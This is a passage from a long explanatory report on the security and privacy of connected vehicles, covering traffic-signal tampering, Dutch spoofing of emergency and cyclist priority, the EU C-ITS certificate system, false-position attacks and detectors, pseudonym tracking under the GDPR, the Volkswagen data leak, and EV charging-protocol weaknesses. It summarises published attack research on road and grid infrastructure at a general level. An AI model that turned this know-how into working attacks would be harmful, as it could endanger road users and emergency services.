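The delay could still be serious. Because the reset requires a visit, an attacker who triggers the safe state can disable junctions faster than technicians can restore them. If each visit took half an hour, three crews would need about 16 hours for a network the size of Michigan's. An attacker could also change the timing of neighbouring junctions so that they no longer work well together, which road agencies might mistake for ordinary congestion. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study which calculated that better timing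 at 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year, so deliberately bad timing could be costly. Red lights along a chosen route could also delay an ambulance.

The safeguard can be defeated. In *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, Ning, Zhang and Remias (2019) worked with an American municipality and, in laboratories, made standard equipment show green in all directions. Some newer cabinets store the permitted combinations in a memory device instead of wire links, but both kinds protect a junction only as long as nobody can tamper with them. The municipality fixed its vulnerable cabinets and warned neighbouring counties.

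The malfunction management unit also monitors only the lamps, not the signal timing message sent to cars, so a light could correctly show red while a false message indicated green. A driver would see the red lamp, but a car that relied on the message alone would have no comparable protection. The security of the message therefore matters more as cars take over more of the driving.

### False cyclists and false ambulances

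Two Dutch cases involved traffic lights that gave priority to senders without properly checking them. In 2020 Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, of the security company Zolder, made lights turn green for cyclists who did not exist. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reported that the lights accepted data from smartphone apps without checking who was sending it. The researchers did not have to be near the junction. Ten local councils had installed the system, and Van Duijn thought more than a hundred lights might have the flaw.

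Talking Traffic, a partnership of local authorities and app makers, answered that the apps could not have produced green lights in conflicting directions, which fits with how signal hardware works. Neelen was mainly concerned that imaginary cyclists arriving from several directions could hold up other traffic, although the two had not tried this. Neelen thought it would be more serious if someone could pose as an ambulance, but had no indication at the time that anyone could.

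Four years later another researcher, Alwin Peppels, built a device that imitates an emergency vehicle's transmitter and used it to change a Dutch traffic light from red to green, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024). The device exploits KAR, a short-range radio system in use since 2005 that lets Dutch emergency vehicles and buses request a green light. The method works over long distances and can affect several junctions at once, according to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*. Newer Dutch lights use a different system and do not have this weakness.

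The authorities could respond much faster to the problem with the cycling apps than to the one with KAR. The operators took the apps offline and rebuilt the system. They could not simply switch off KAR, because ambulances depend on it, and experts expected replacing tens of thousands of installations to take until 2030. The receivers often sit in separate boxes, so the lights can stay, but somebody has to visit each installation.

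The replacement had begun before Peppels' demonstration. By the end of 2021 the Netherlands had converted more than 1,000 lights to the newer type, which can receive an ambulance's request over the internet, according to Pitane Blue's *ambulance sector wins award with innovative project* (2021). With these lights, the ambulance needs no special radio, and nearby drivers can get a warning in their navigation apps. The ministry had announced another €10 million for such lights, preferably on routes that priority vehicles use. A few thousand smart lights were in operation by April 2026, when a group of provinces launched the new cycling app, according to DutchNews.nl's *App to give cyclists faster green lights at junctions* (2026).

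That app is meant to keep cyclists anonymous, but after 2020 a traffic light also needs some assurance that the cyclist exists. Europe's certificate system for C-ITS is designed to verify that a sender is genuine without revealing who the sender is.

### How a car proves that it may send a message

The system starts with a digital signature. Each vehicle or roadside unit has a private key, which is a secret number kept in protected hardware, and a matching public key that others may see. The sender computes a signature from the message with the private key. A receiver checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. The signature also covers the time of sending, so a receiver can reject an old message that has been recorded and replayed.

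A valid signature is useless to a receiver that doesn't know whose key it is. The sender therefore attaches a certificate, in which an authority confirms that the key's holder may send certain kinds of message. An ordinary car's certificate covers vehicle status messages but not signal timing messages. An ambulance's certificate can also cover the claim to be an emergency vehicle on a call. KAR lacked this kind of check on what a sender may claim.

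The receiver has to trust the authority as well, so the system has several levels:

1. At EU level, a trust list manager signs a list of the root authorities that everyone should accept.
2. Each root authority certifies the enrolment authorities and authorisation authorities below it.
3. An enrolment authority registers a vehicle and gives it a long-term enrolment certificate. The vehicle uses this only to deal with the authorities, never in messages on the road.
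4. The vehicle asks an authorisation authority for a supply of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which contain no name or number plate. The authorisation authority asks the enrolment authority whether the vehicle is entitled to them, and learns only the answer.
5. The vehicle signs its messages with one pseudonym certificate for a while and then changes to another.
6. A receiver checks the message against the pseudonym certificate, that certificate against the authorisation authority's, and so on up to the root authority and the EU list.

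The enrolment authority knows the vehicle but not its pseudonyms, while the authorisation authority has only the pseudonyms, so they would have to combine their records to identify a sender. Even so, changing pseudonyms may not prevent tracking in practice. A roadside unit gets its certificates through the same chain, but its identity does not need to be hidden.

Revocation, the withdrawal of trust, is fairly slow for vehicles. A root authority can publish a list of authorities that receivers should no longer accept, but for a single vehicle Europe relies mainly on expiry. The enrolment authority marks the vehicle as excluded, and the authorisation authority then refuses to issue it new pseudonym certificates. Each certificate is valid for at most a week, but European policy lets a vehicle load them up to three months ahead. A car excluded on 1 March could therefore keep sending validly signed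 messages until the end of May. The American design also distributes lists of revoked vehicle certificates, which works faster but requires every car to keep downloading the lists.

The system also depends on accurate time, which roadside units generally take from navigation satellites. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes tests in which researchers fed false satellite signals to real roadside units. The service deteriorated and eventually stopped, and the system did not detect the manipulation. Signatures are little help because the false time enters the unit before it signs anything. On a street, some vehicles near a unit might well receive false signals while others receive genuine ones, but the researchers left this case for later work.

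### A valid certificate and a false position

A certificate proves that a sender is allowed to send messages, but not that their content is true. A car with a broken position sensor will report the wrong position with a valid signature, and so will a car whose owner has tampered with its equipment.

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines how much damage a single certified car near a junction could do by lying about its position and speed, even if the certificate system worked perfectly. It targets I-SIG, a signal control system developed with funding from the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG plans the green phases from the data that connected cars broadcast, and in earlier tests at junctions in Arizona and California it had cut total delay by 26.6 per cent.

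In simulation, false data from one vehicle raised the total delay by as much as 68.1 per cent, which more than cancels the benefit of I-SIG. If the delay without I-SIG is 100, I-SIG reduces it to 73.4, and the attack can then raise it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4.

The researchers then simulated a real junction, using its layout and traffic counts from an hour of video. They ran each setting three times, for an hour each time. By default, I-SIG plans two stages (groups of green phases) ahead, because roadside computers are too slow for more. The researchers also tried five.

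| Share of cars with the radio | Added delay, two stages (default) | Added delay, five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

When the system plans only two stages ahead, one car that seems to arrive late can distort the whole plan. Planning further ahead nearly solves this, but only if every car has the radio. Otherwise, the system estimates the positions of cars without the radio from the reports of cars that have it, and one false report can make it infer a long queue that isn't there and give that queue green time while other cars wait.

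The study's most striking result came from a run with five stages and 75 per cent of cars equipped, in which left-turning cars filled their lane and blocked the road behind them. After that, 22 per cent of the cars arriving from that direction needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. That run used a non-default setting. All of these results come from simulations, and none involved conflicting greens.

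The figures do not transfer directly to Europe, where too few cars have the short-range radio for any city to plan its green phases from their messages. Dutch smart lights also still have loops and other sensors. I-SIG located the attacking car only from the attacker's own messages, and Chen and colleagues suggested using the existing loops at the stop line as a second source. The study is most useful as a warning to cities thinking of removing their loops once enough cars have radios.

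Researchers have only recently begun to examine how cars would react to a wide range of false messages in the European format. Most test collections contain recorded messages for testing detection methods, so they cannot show whether a car that brakes for a false hazard would slow down the traffic behind it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulation that feeds each vehicle's reaction back into the traffic and records the vehicles' true positions, the messages and the outcomes.

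### Plausibility and misbehaviour checks

A signature cannot establish that a message is true, so the receiver has to judge its content. A plausibility check tests one message, or a few in a row, against the laws of physics and the receiver's own observations. Misbehaviour detection is meant to identify unreliable senders, so that others can ignore them or an authority can exclude them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) describes VeReMi, a public dataset for testing detectors of false messages. The dataset includes cars that report random positions, always report the same position, or shift their true position by a fixed amount. Other cars report random speeds or send correct data too late. A car that seems to jump 200 metres in a tenth of a second is obviously wrong, but a fixed shift is harder to notice because the car's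 reported movement is smooth and only its location is false.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) sets out two simple position checks. The receiver drops a report if the sender claims to be further away than its radio could reach. It also drops the report if the claimed distance differs too much from the distance that the strength of the radio signal suggests. If *c* is the claimed distance, *e* the estimate from the signal and *t* the tolerance, the report fails when

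|*c* − *e*| > *t* × *e*

Suppose the tolerance is 20 per cent and an honest car is 100 metres away, but a weak estimate puts it at 80 metres. The difference is 20 metres and the limit is 0.2 × 80 = 16 metres, so the receiver drops a true report. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the receiver drops about 5 per cent of honest reports. A car that sends one message a second would have about three messages dropped every minute.

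For that reason, the check does not penalise the sender of a dropped report. When penalties were tried, measurement noise lowered the trust scores of honest cars. The second check also fails for reports that another car has passed on, because the receiver has no radio signal from the original sender.

A traffic light can use better evidence, such as camera images. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues built a detector for the attacks on I-SIG. Its main difficulty is range. A traffic camera can reliably detect cars up to about 100 metres away, but the radio reaches 300 metres or more, so an attacker can claim to be beyond the cameras' range.

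The detector deals with this by working outwards from the cars visible to the cameras. It uses a standard traffic model in which a driver keeps a distance of *v* × *r* + *d* from the car in front, where *v* is the speed limit, *r* the reaction time and *d* the gap when stationary. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a gap of 8 metres, the next car should be about 29 metres behind. The detector treats a car as suspicious if its reported position is far from the one the model predicts. It then recalculates the signal plan without that car to check whether the car caused extra delay.

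In simulation, Shen and colleagues' detector caught at least 95 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms in up to 7 per cent of cases. When every car was equipped, it caught all the attacks and raised no false alarms. These figures are for analysis after the event. A live version has to wait some seconds for more camera images, and it raised the false alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points.

Because attackers are presumably rare, a false alarm rate of 7 per cent would make most alarms false. Suppose a detector with these rates checked 10,000 cars, 10 of which were sending false data. It would catch 9 or 10 of the attackers but also flag about 700 honest cars, so only about one alarm in 75 would be correct. This may be acceptable if the only consequence is that a traffic light ignores a message and relies on its loops instead, but it would be a very poor basis for cancelling a car's certificates.

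Cars can also compare reports with each other, with a similar trade-off between accepting false messages and rejecting true ones. *CATS* (2025) describes a trust system tested in simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston. In one test, 5 per cent of the vehicles misbehaved, half because of a faulty sensor and half as attackers. The system let through 257 times fewer false messages than an older reputation system tuned to catch them, but wrongly dropped three times as many good messages as the older system did when tuned to avoid that error. Because these ratios use two different settings of the older system, they give little indication of how many errors a driver would encounter. The approach also needs several equipped cars to see the same object, which will rarely happen in Europe for years.

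The right balance depends on the message. If a traffic light wrongly ignores a bicycle, the cyclist has a short wait. If a car wrongly ignores a warning about a crash around the bend, the technology may provide no benefit, but braking hard for a false warning may cause a crash. Until the checks improve, it makes sense for cars to pass unconfirmed messages on to the driver but not brake automatically in response.

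Pseudonyms also make detection harder. A receiver that has marked a car as untrustworthy may have to start again when the car changes its certificate, and a car with many valid certificates might be able to appear as several vehicles. Only the authorities can link the pseudonyms, so receivers would have to report suspicious messages to someone who can investigate. The European standards body ETSI has defined a format for such reports, but Europe has not decided who would collect them or how much evidence would justify excluding a vehicle.

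### The EU credential system in 2026

The EU C-ITS security credential management system already supports services on the road. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, currently manages it. Authorities and companies participate by agreeing to follow common specifications, because the Council blocked the 2019 act.

In April 2026 the European Commission was still preparing EU specifications for the credential system, which would replace this arrangement. The work also covers central C-ITS stations, the servers that send messages on behalf of many junctions or vehicles. These servers matter because much of the data for traffic lights now travels over the internet, and a break-in at one of them could affect far more junctions than a break-in at one roadside unit.

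Some member states no longer count services as C-ITS if their messages are not secured and trusted, but these services can continue to operate. Some may protect their data in other ways, such as an encrypted connection between an app and its provider, but that protects only the provider's users. A passing car of another make has no common way to check who sent a message, so it might not be able to distinguish a well-run city service from someone transmitting false messages.

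## From 2017: location data and the privacy of drivers

A certificate shows the receiver that a C-ITS message comes from an authorised sender, but the message itself is unencrypted because any passing car must be able to read it. In October 2017, when the Commission still planned to start deployment in 2019, the EU's national data protection authorities assessed this design in *Parecer 03/2017 sobre o tratamento de dados pessoais* (2017), an opinion of their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in May 2018.

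The authorities applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information about a person who is identified or could be. They counted a vehicle status message as personal data, although it contains no name, because the certificate attached to it belongs to only one vehicle at a time and because most people travel so regularly that a few points on a route can single them out.

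A car sends a message with its location about every 4 metres, so a 20-minute drive at 50 km/h produces roughly 4,200 messages. Some of these could also reveal an offence, such as driving through a red light. The GDPR allows the use of data about offences only under official control or a specific law, so the authorities wanted developers to keep such information out of the first C-ITS services.

The Commission's expert group argued for lighter duties, since only the certificate authorities could link a pseudonym to a vehicle. The Article 29 Working Party rejected this because pseudonymised data are still personal data. It also doubted that changing pseudonyms would hide a car, since anyone nearby could notice one certificate disappear and another appear in its place.

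### Why consent fits a car badly

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The manufacturer is usually the controller for data sent to its back end, and the road authority usually is for messages recorded at a traffic light. Each controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and must collect only what its purpose requires (data minimisation).

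Consent is the best-known legal basis. It must be free, informed and specific to a purpose, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The Working Party added that a dealer may not tie consent to the contract for buying or leasing the car.

Suppose the owner of the electric car described earlier accepts the manufacturer's data terms in the app. The owner's partner drives the car on Saturdays, and a colleague shares the weekday commute. The route data can reveal something about all three, but only the owner has agreed to the terms. Company cars add another problem, because employees are not free to refuse their employer.

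Broadcasting makes consent even harder, because a driver cannot know who receives the messages. The expert group suggested marking each message with the driver's preferences. The Working Party considered this a good start but not a solution. The markings would protect drivers only if receivers chose to respect them.

The other legal bases also had problems. Drivers have no contract with most of the other drivers and road authorities that receive their messages. A controller can sometimes rely on its own legitimate interests, but it must weigh them against the driver's, and the Working Party warned against using this basis as a last resort for difficult cases.

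For the long term, the authorities wanted an EU law that made the processing a legal obligation, as with eCall, after an assessment of whether the processing was necessary and proportionate. Whatever the legal basis, C-ITS functions should be off by default, and drivers should be able to choose when, where and how often their cars transmit.

The default setting is the weakest part of this advice. The Working Party accepted that low participation could undermine C-ITS as a safety tool, but expected the benefits to persuade enough drivers to join. But the first drivers to switch it on would gain very little, because hardly anyone else would be sending data.

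The 2019 delegated act could not easily have provided the legal obligation, because it left installation voluntary. The Commission asked for a formal opinion on the act five days after adopting it, and the EDPB (2019) pointed to its earlier comments on the draft. After the Council blocked the act, companies had to rely on the other legal bases. Volkswagen drivers can turn off both sending and receiving hazard warnings, according to the Dutch foundation Privacy First.

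### Reading data from the car

The ePrivacy Directive, known mainly for cookie banners, also applies to connected cars. Its Article 5(3) requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. The main exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for providing a service the user has explicitly requested. In *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design*, Zanfir-Fortuna and Colbert highlighted the European Data Protection Board's treatment of this rule as a key point of its 2020 draft guidelines.

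If the owner opens the app to check the battery level, the manufacturer may read the level from the car without asking again. Reading it to study how batteries age serves a different purpose and would normally need consent. The manufacturer also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for what it does with the data afterwards.

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) after a public consultation. According to a summary of the draft on the legal website JD Supra, the guidelines single out location data, biometric data and data that could reveal offences as needing special care. Companies should collect location data only when it is absolutely necessary. To detect whether a car is moving, for example, they can use its motion sensor.

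The guidelines take a similar approach to insurance priced by how people drive. Telematics Wire's *EDPB issues guidelines on Connected Cars* reported that insurers should receive only numerical scores. This is a good example of data minimisation, because an insurer can use a score to set the premium without learning where the customer has been.

The European Data Protection Board listed poor-quality consent among the risks of connected mobility, according to Agence Europe's *Connected mobility, EDPB launches consultation on its guidelines*. This is a problem for manufacturers because the ePrivacy rule often requires consent where valid consent is hard to get.

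### How well changing pseudonyms works

Researchers have repeatedly reconstructed cars' routes by linking their pseudonyms, though the results depend heavily on how many messages the eavesdropper can receive. In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010), Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues simulated 25 to 250 cars on one square kilometre of central Boston for 1,000 seconds. Their eavesdropper received every message and predicted each car's next position from its movement.

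An eavesdropper could still follow the average car for about 700 to 800 seconds when cars sent one message a second and changed pseudonym with each message. When cars kept each pseudonym for 4 to 10 seconds, the eavesdropper could track them almost completely. Most tracking errors happened at junctions, where the paths of several cars crossed.

Few real eavesdroppers could hear everything. In a test with real equipment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, two receivers could locate one vehicle nearly half the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Prove Connected Cars Can Be Tracked*. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) gives 40 per cent for two receivers and 90 per cent for eight. The 90 per cent figure was a projection for covering eight of the campus's 21 junctions. The researchers estimated that a network for the nearby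 city of Enschede would cost around $362,000, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

The most useful study for Europe is *How well can your car be tracked* (Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, 2021), which used a simulation of 214,315 cars in Luxembourg to test the rules for changing pseudonyms recommended in EU security policy. A car changes pseudonym when it starts a new trip and again after 800 to 1,500 metres. The third change comes after at least another 800 metres plus a further two to six minutes of driving, and later changes are at least 10 kilometres apart. The rules are meant to split 95 per cent of trips into at least three parts, so that nobody can connect the start of a trip to its end. In the simulation, only about 81 per cent of trips were split into at least three parts.

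The eavesdropper listened at 50, 100 or 200 junctions, with a range of 100 metres at each. Some cars changed pseudonym within range, which made the change easy to follow. Others reappeared at a later junction under a new pseudonym, and the eavesdropper had to match them to cars it had heard earlier.

| Times a car reappeared under a new pseudonym | Cars, 200 junctions | Whole route linked | Cars, 50 junctions | Whole route linked |
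|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83,822 | 100% | 107,616 | 100% |
| 1 | 91,624 | 74% | 55,144 | 73% |
| 2 | 29,740 | 63% | 6,258 | 61% |
| 3 | 311 | 63% | 11 | 73% |
| All observed cars | 205,497 | 83% | 169,029 | 90% |

The totals include cars whose pseudonym changes were never hidden, so they make pseudonyms look less effective than they are. Without those cars, the eavesdropper's success rate with 200 junctions is about 71 per cent. "Whole route" means only the part between the first and last sighting, and an eavesdropper with 50 junctions sees less of each trip, which is why the totals seem to show that an eavesdropper does better with fewer junctions.

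Most of this success came from the cars' dimensions, which the messages include. With 200 junctions, only 12 per cent of the links based on positions and times alone were correct. Adding length and width raised this to 71 per cent. Of the roughly 322,000 cars registered in Luxembourg, 99 had a unique combination of length and width, so changing pseudonyms could not hide them.

In 2017, the Working Party recommended blurring such fixed properties. Rounding the dimensions more coarsely would make cars harder to tell apart, but it would also make collision warnings somewhat less accurate.

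Escher and colleagues assumed that every car had the radio. Today fewer than one in a hundred does, which makes tracking easier because so few other cars are transmitting. If Volkswagen's equipped cars were spread evenly across the EU, there would be a two-in-three chance that none of the 50 cars nearest to one of them had the radio. In that case, when the car changed its pseudonym, the only new pseudonym in the area would have to be its own.

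One proposed remedy is the mix zone, an area where cars change pseudonyms together while hiding their messages from outsiders. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) reports that linking a car's old and new pseudonyms became easier outside rush hour, when fewer cars were in the zone, and proposes adding decoy messages.

Changing pseudonyms more often also reduces safety. A nearby car may treat the old and new pseudonyms as two vehicles, creating a "ghost" on its map of the surroundings. If the sender stays silent for a few seconds to conceal the change, it disappears from that map. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* (2025) describes simulations of a junction in which cars changed pseudonym every two minutes and then stayed silent for 3 to 13 seconds. This gave drivers decent privacy but drastically reduced safety.

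European standards therefore let a safety application block pseudonym changes during a dangerous situation, for up to 255 seconds at a time. The application can renew the block indefinitely, so a faulty or malicious one could keep a car on the same pseudonym. In March 2025 the standards still did not specify when a car should change its pseudonym, according to ETSI.

### From a route to a name

A linked route does not identify the driver by itself. The best-known evidence on how easily location data can identify people comes from mobile phones. In *Unique in the Crowd*, published in 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the area covered by a phone mast, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

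A unique record in a dataset reveals a person's name only if someone already knows four places and times for that person, from social media or receipts for example, and finds the record that matches. The finding also applies well to a manufacturer's back end, which may hold months of positions for each car, usually far more precise than those from a phone mast.

The phone finding carries over to cars less well in other respects. A phone generally goes everywhere with one person, while a car stays in the car park and may have several drivers, so its record sometimes describes a household. The phone records also kept all of a person's location points under one identifier, which the changing pseudonyms used by cars are meant to prevent.

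Even separate trips can put privacy at risk. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, took two real datasets of single trips without user identifiers and tried to work out which trips belonged to the same person. They found a significant risk of re-identification, especially for people who often visited places that few others did. Truncating the trips did not reliably reduce this risk. A driver who lives at the end of a country lane is therefore probably easier to identify than one who parks outside a block of flats.

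Charging records can identify the driver behind an anonymous route, because a public charging session often comes with a contract and a bill. If the route includes a stop at the same charger at the same time, that one match may be enough. Someone who charges in public once a week gives the mobility service provider about four such records of time and place a month.

Home charging data, such as the car's departure time and charging schedule, indicate when someone is usually at home, and a break in the pattern may reveal a holiday. These records are needed for billing or for managing the local grid, but neither purpose requires combining them with the car's route.

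### The Volkswagen leak

In December 2024 it became public that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars accessible in Amazon's cloud. The cars' owners had signed up for online services. According to *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* (Złotowski, 2025), a parliamentary question to the European Commission, the data included location, battery level and the times when drivers switched the car on and off.

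The location data were precise for about 460,000 cars, though Electrek (2024) put the number at 466,000. According to PPC Land, coordinates for Volkswagen and Seat models were accurate to 10 centimetres and showed where the cars had been parked. Motor1 reported that the data covered 35 electric cars of the Hamburg police, as well as politicians, business people and drivers at the US air base at Ramstein. The data also covered suspected intelligence employees.

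Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* attributes the leak to a misconfiguration in two of Cariad's applications rather than an attack on the cars. The data had been accessible for several months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Location data from 800,000 Volkswagen vehicles exposed by cloud misconfiguration* (2024), a whistleblower alerted the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of ethical hackers, helped to uncover the extent of the leak. The club informed Cariad on 26 November and contacted the federal interior ministry and the state police. Volkswagen and Cariad had 30 days to fix the problem before publication, and Cariad did so quickly.

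Volkswagen said in a statement quoted by Evertiq that the club had needed "a high level of expertise and a considerable investment of time" to extract individual customers' data, and that it had bypassed several security mechanisms and combined different datasets. The club described the data as easily accessible. Even on Volkswagen's account, an outsider was able to connect cars to named customers. Cariad said it did not itself combine data to profile individuals, but the risk came from storing data that others could combine.

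The data protection authority of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's home state, supervises the company. Under the GDPR, failing to secure the data and collecting more than necessary are separate breaches. Better security would have prevented this leak, but it would not justify keeping months of parking positions accurate to 10 centimetres.

### What safety functions need

Safety is a good reason to transmit precise locations. Collision warnings depend on knowing which lane a car is in, and eCall has to direct an ambulance to the right side of a motorway. Wiedersheim and colleagues found that a random error of only 1 or 2 metres in the reported position made tracking much harder, but many safety applications could not work with that much error.

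However, these functions rarely need a location history. A car approaching a junction needs the positions of other cars for only a few seconds, and a road authority measuring journey times can delete individual records after calculating an average. The strongest reason to store data for longer is to investigate crashes and defects. A manufacturer may need months of braking data to check whether an update has changed how the brakes work, but it seldom needs to know where the driver lives.

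Privacy and safety therefore conflict in broadcast messages, because their precision helps both the car behind and an eavesdropper. The conflict is much weaker in back ends, where a company can keep data for less time or make it less precise without affecting emergency calls.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and other digital laws to cut companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposed change to the definition of personal data matters most for C-ITS. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation did.

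A road authority could then argue that pseudonymous messages were not personal data in its hands. The Luxembourg simulation suggests some caution, because an authority with receivers at 200 junctions might well be able to reconstruct someone's route from home to work.

The member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition of personal data in their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they also added wording on pseudonymisation. Vehicle messages would thus remain under broadly the same rules as now. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, still criticised the position as a whole, arguing that it makes data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

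The package would also change the rules on ePrivacy and on reporting data leaks, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Lawmakers wrote the ePrivacy changes mainly with websites in mind, but any new exception to the need for consent before reading data from a device could also apply to a car. In *Ranking*, the privacy organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone. The current rules apply until a final text agreed by Parliament and the Council takes effect.

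## From 2017: the security of charging stations and the power grid

In December 2017 Mathias Dalheimer, a researcher at a German Fraunhofer institute, showed how easily someone could charge an electric car at a stranger's expense. Public chargers identified customers by a number stored on a card, which anyone could read and copy onto another card. Nearly all charging cards had this weakness, according to the Chaos Computer Club (2017), which hosted Dalheimer's talk at its annual congress.

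Chargers also often sent the card numbers to the operator without encryption, and most let someone with a USB stick change their settings. Fraunhofer pointed out that victims might have trouble proving the fraud, because a charging session at another company's station can take weeks to appear on the bill. NewMotion, one of the card providers, replied that it knew of no misuse and advised customers to check their bills.

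Researchers have since tested the other connections used in a charging session and repeatedly found devices that accept commands without verifying the sender. Some of these connections control the current into a battery or the power of thousands of chargers, so an attack could do much more harm than a false bill.

### What each link controls

| Link | What it controls | Protection |
|---|---|---|
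| Electrical handshake in the cable | Whether charging may start, and the maximum current for ordinary charging | None, apart from the need to reach the plug |
| ISO 15118, between car and charger | Voltage, current, end of session, automatic payment | TLS encryption, optional in the versions now in use |
| OCPP, between charger and back end | Start, stop, power, settings, software | TLS encryption, optional in version 1.6 and compulsory from version 2.0.1 |
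| Grid company to charger or household | Upper limit on power | Differs by country |

Charging starts with an electrical handshake between the car and the charger. Resistors in the plug let the car detect the cable and lock it in place. The charger then sends 1,000 pulses a second, and their length indicates the maximum current the car may draw. For ordinary alternating-current charging, a pulse that fills 10 per cent of each cycle means 6 amperes, and each further percentage point adds 0.6 amperes. An 11-kilowatt wallbox, which supplies 16 amperes on each of three phases, therefore uses pulses of about 27 per cent.

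At the minimum current of 6 amperes, a three-phase wallbox at 230 volts draws 3 × 230 × 6 = 4,140 watts. This is just under the 4.2 kilowatts that German grid companies must leave a charger when they limit it, so the wallbox can stay within the limit without ending the charge.

This handshake does not use cryptography. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports*, hid a small device in the connector and found that 20 chargers, covering seven charging standards, accepted its false signals. The device could prevent charging or lock the plug in the car. An attacker would have to fit a device to each connector, which limits the scale of the attack and increases the chance that somebody notices.

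Fast charging needs a fuller exchange. A fast charger converts the grid's alternating current into direct current and feeds it straight to the battery, so it must know how much the battery can take. A pulse of 5 per cent signals that the two sides should switch to digital messages, which travel over the same thin control wires in the cable. The ISO 15118 standards define most of this exchange:

1. The car and the charger form a small private network over the cable.
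2. They settle whether to use TLS, the encryption that also protects websites, and which version of the protocol to use.
3. The driver pays with a card or an app, or the car identifies itself.
4. The car repeatedly requests a current, and the charger supplies it and reports the voltage and current it measures.
5. The car lowers its request as the battery fills, then ends the session.

With TLS, outsiders cannot read or alter the messages, and the charger proves with a certificate that it belongs to a recognised network. The oldest version of the protocol, from 2012, has no TLS. ISO 15118-2, from 2014, makes TLS optional. ISO 15118-20, from 2022, makes it compulsory and requires the car to prove its identity too.

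Charging stations can identify a car automatically in two ways, which feel the same to the driver. Plug and Charge uses a certificate in the car and works only over TLS. Autocharge uses a simpler identifier that the car sends over the cable, and an attacker who imitates it can charge at the owner's expense. For this reason, some companies refuse to offer Autocharge.

A charger communicates with its operator's back end through the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP). Version 1.6 supports TLS encryption but doesn't require it, while versions 2.0.1 and 2.1 do, according to Bean and Manias (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*. Sheppard, Wadhams and colleagues (2025) report in *Wicked Problem, Parsimonious Solution* that version 1.6 is still more common at public stations. An operator can run the version 1.6 connection through a virtual private network, an encrypted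 tunnel across the internet, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the operator does this.

Grid companies form the last link. *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Joglekar, Eze and colleagues, 2026) describes how they exchange data with operators to coordinate charging. In some countries, grid companies can also limit chargers directly. Germany intends to send such commands through the smart meter gateway, a communication unit in the building that must meet federal security requirements. A false command on this link could slow many chargers at once but could not make a charger exceed its normal power.

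### How many chargers use encryption

In *Current Affairs*, Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic (2024) built a portable device that imitates a car and plugged it into 325 public fast chargers to find out how many offer TLS. The chargers came from 26 manufacturers and were in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Hungary and Croatia. Only 12 per cent offered TLS, and only 6 per cent did so in line with the standard. All the chargers accepted unencrypted sessions, and none supported ISO 15118-20.

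Some of the encryption was unintentional. One manufacturer's chargers all carried the same certificate, which had expired in 2013, before the company built them. Another company had shipped a development version of its software with test certificates. A third had left on a debugging function that sent out the encryption keys unprotected, so anyone listening could decrypt the session.

Only 64 of the 325 chargers were in the EU. A later study found somewhat better results in Germany, which has far more fast chargers than Hungary or Croatia. Löw, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested stations from the main combinations of operator and manufacturer in *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity*, and assumed that all stations with the same combination behave alike. Their results cover 51.9 per cent of about 41,000 fast-charging points, and 27.4 per cent of the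 points covered offered TLS.

If none of the other points had TLS, the national share would be 0.519 × 27.4 per cent, or about 14 per cent. The share is probably between 14 and 27 per cent, since Löw and colleagues expect TLS to be less common among small operators than among the large ones they tested. The estimate is rough because they checked their assumption at only 16 stations of three operators, plus 25 from the earlier survey. It is also not evidence that encryption has spread since 2024, because the two studies chose their chargers differently.

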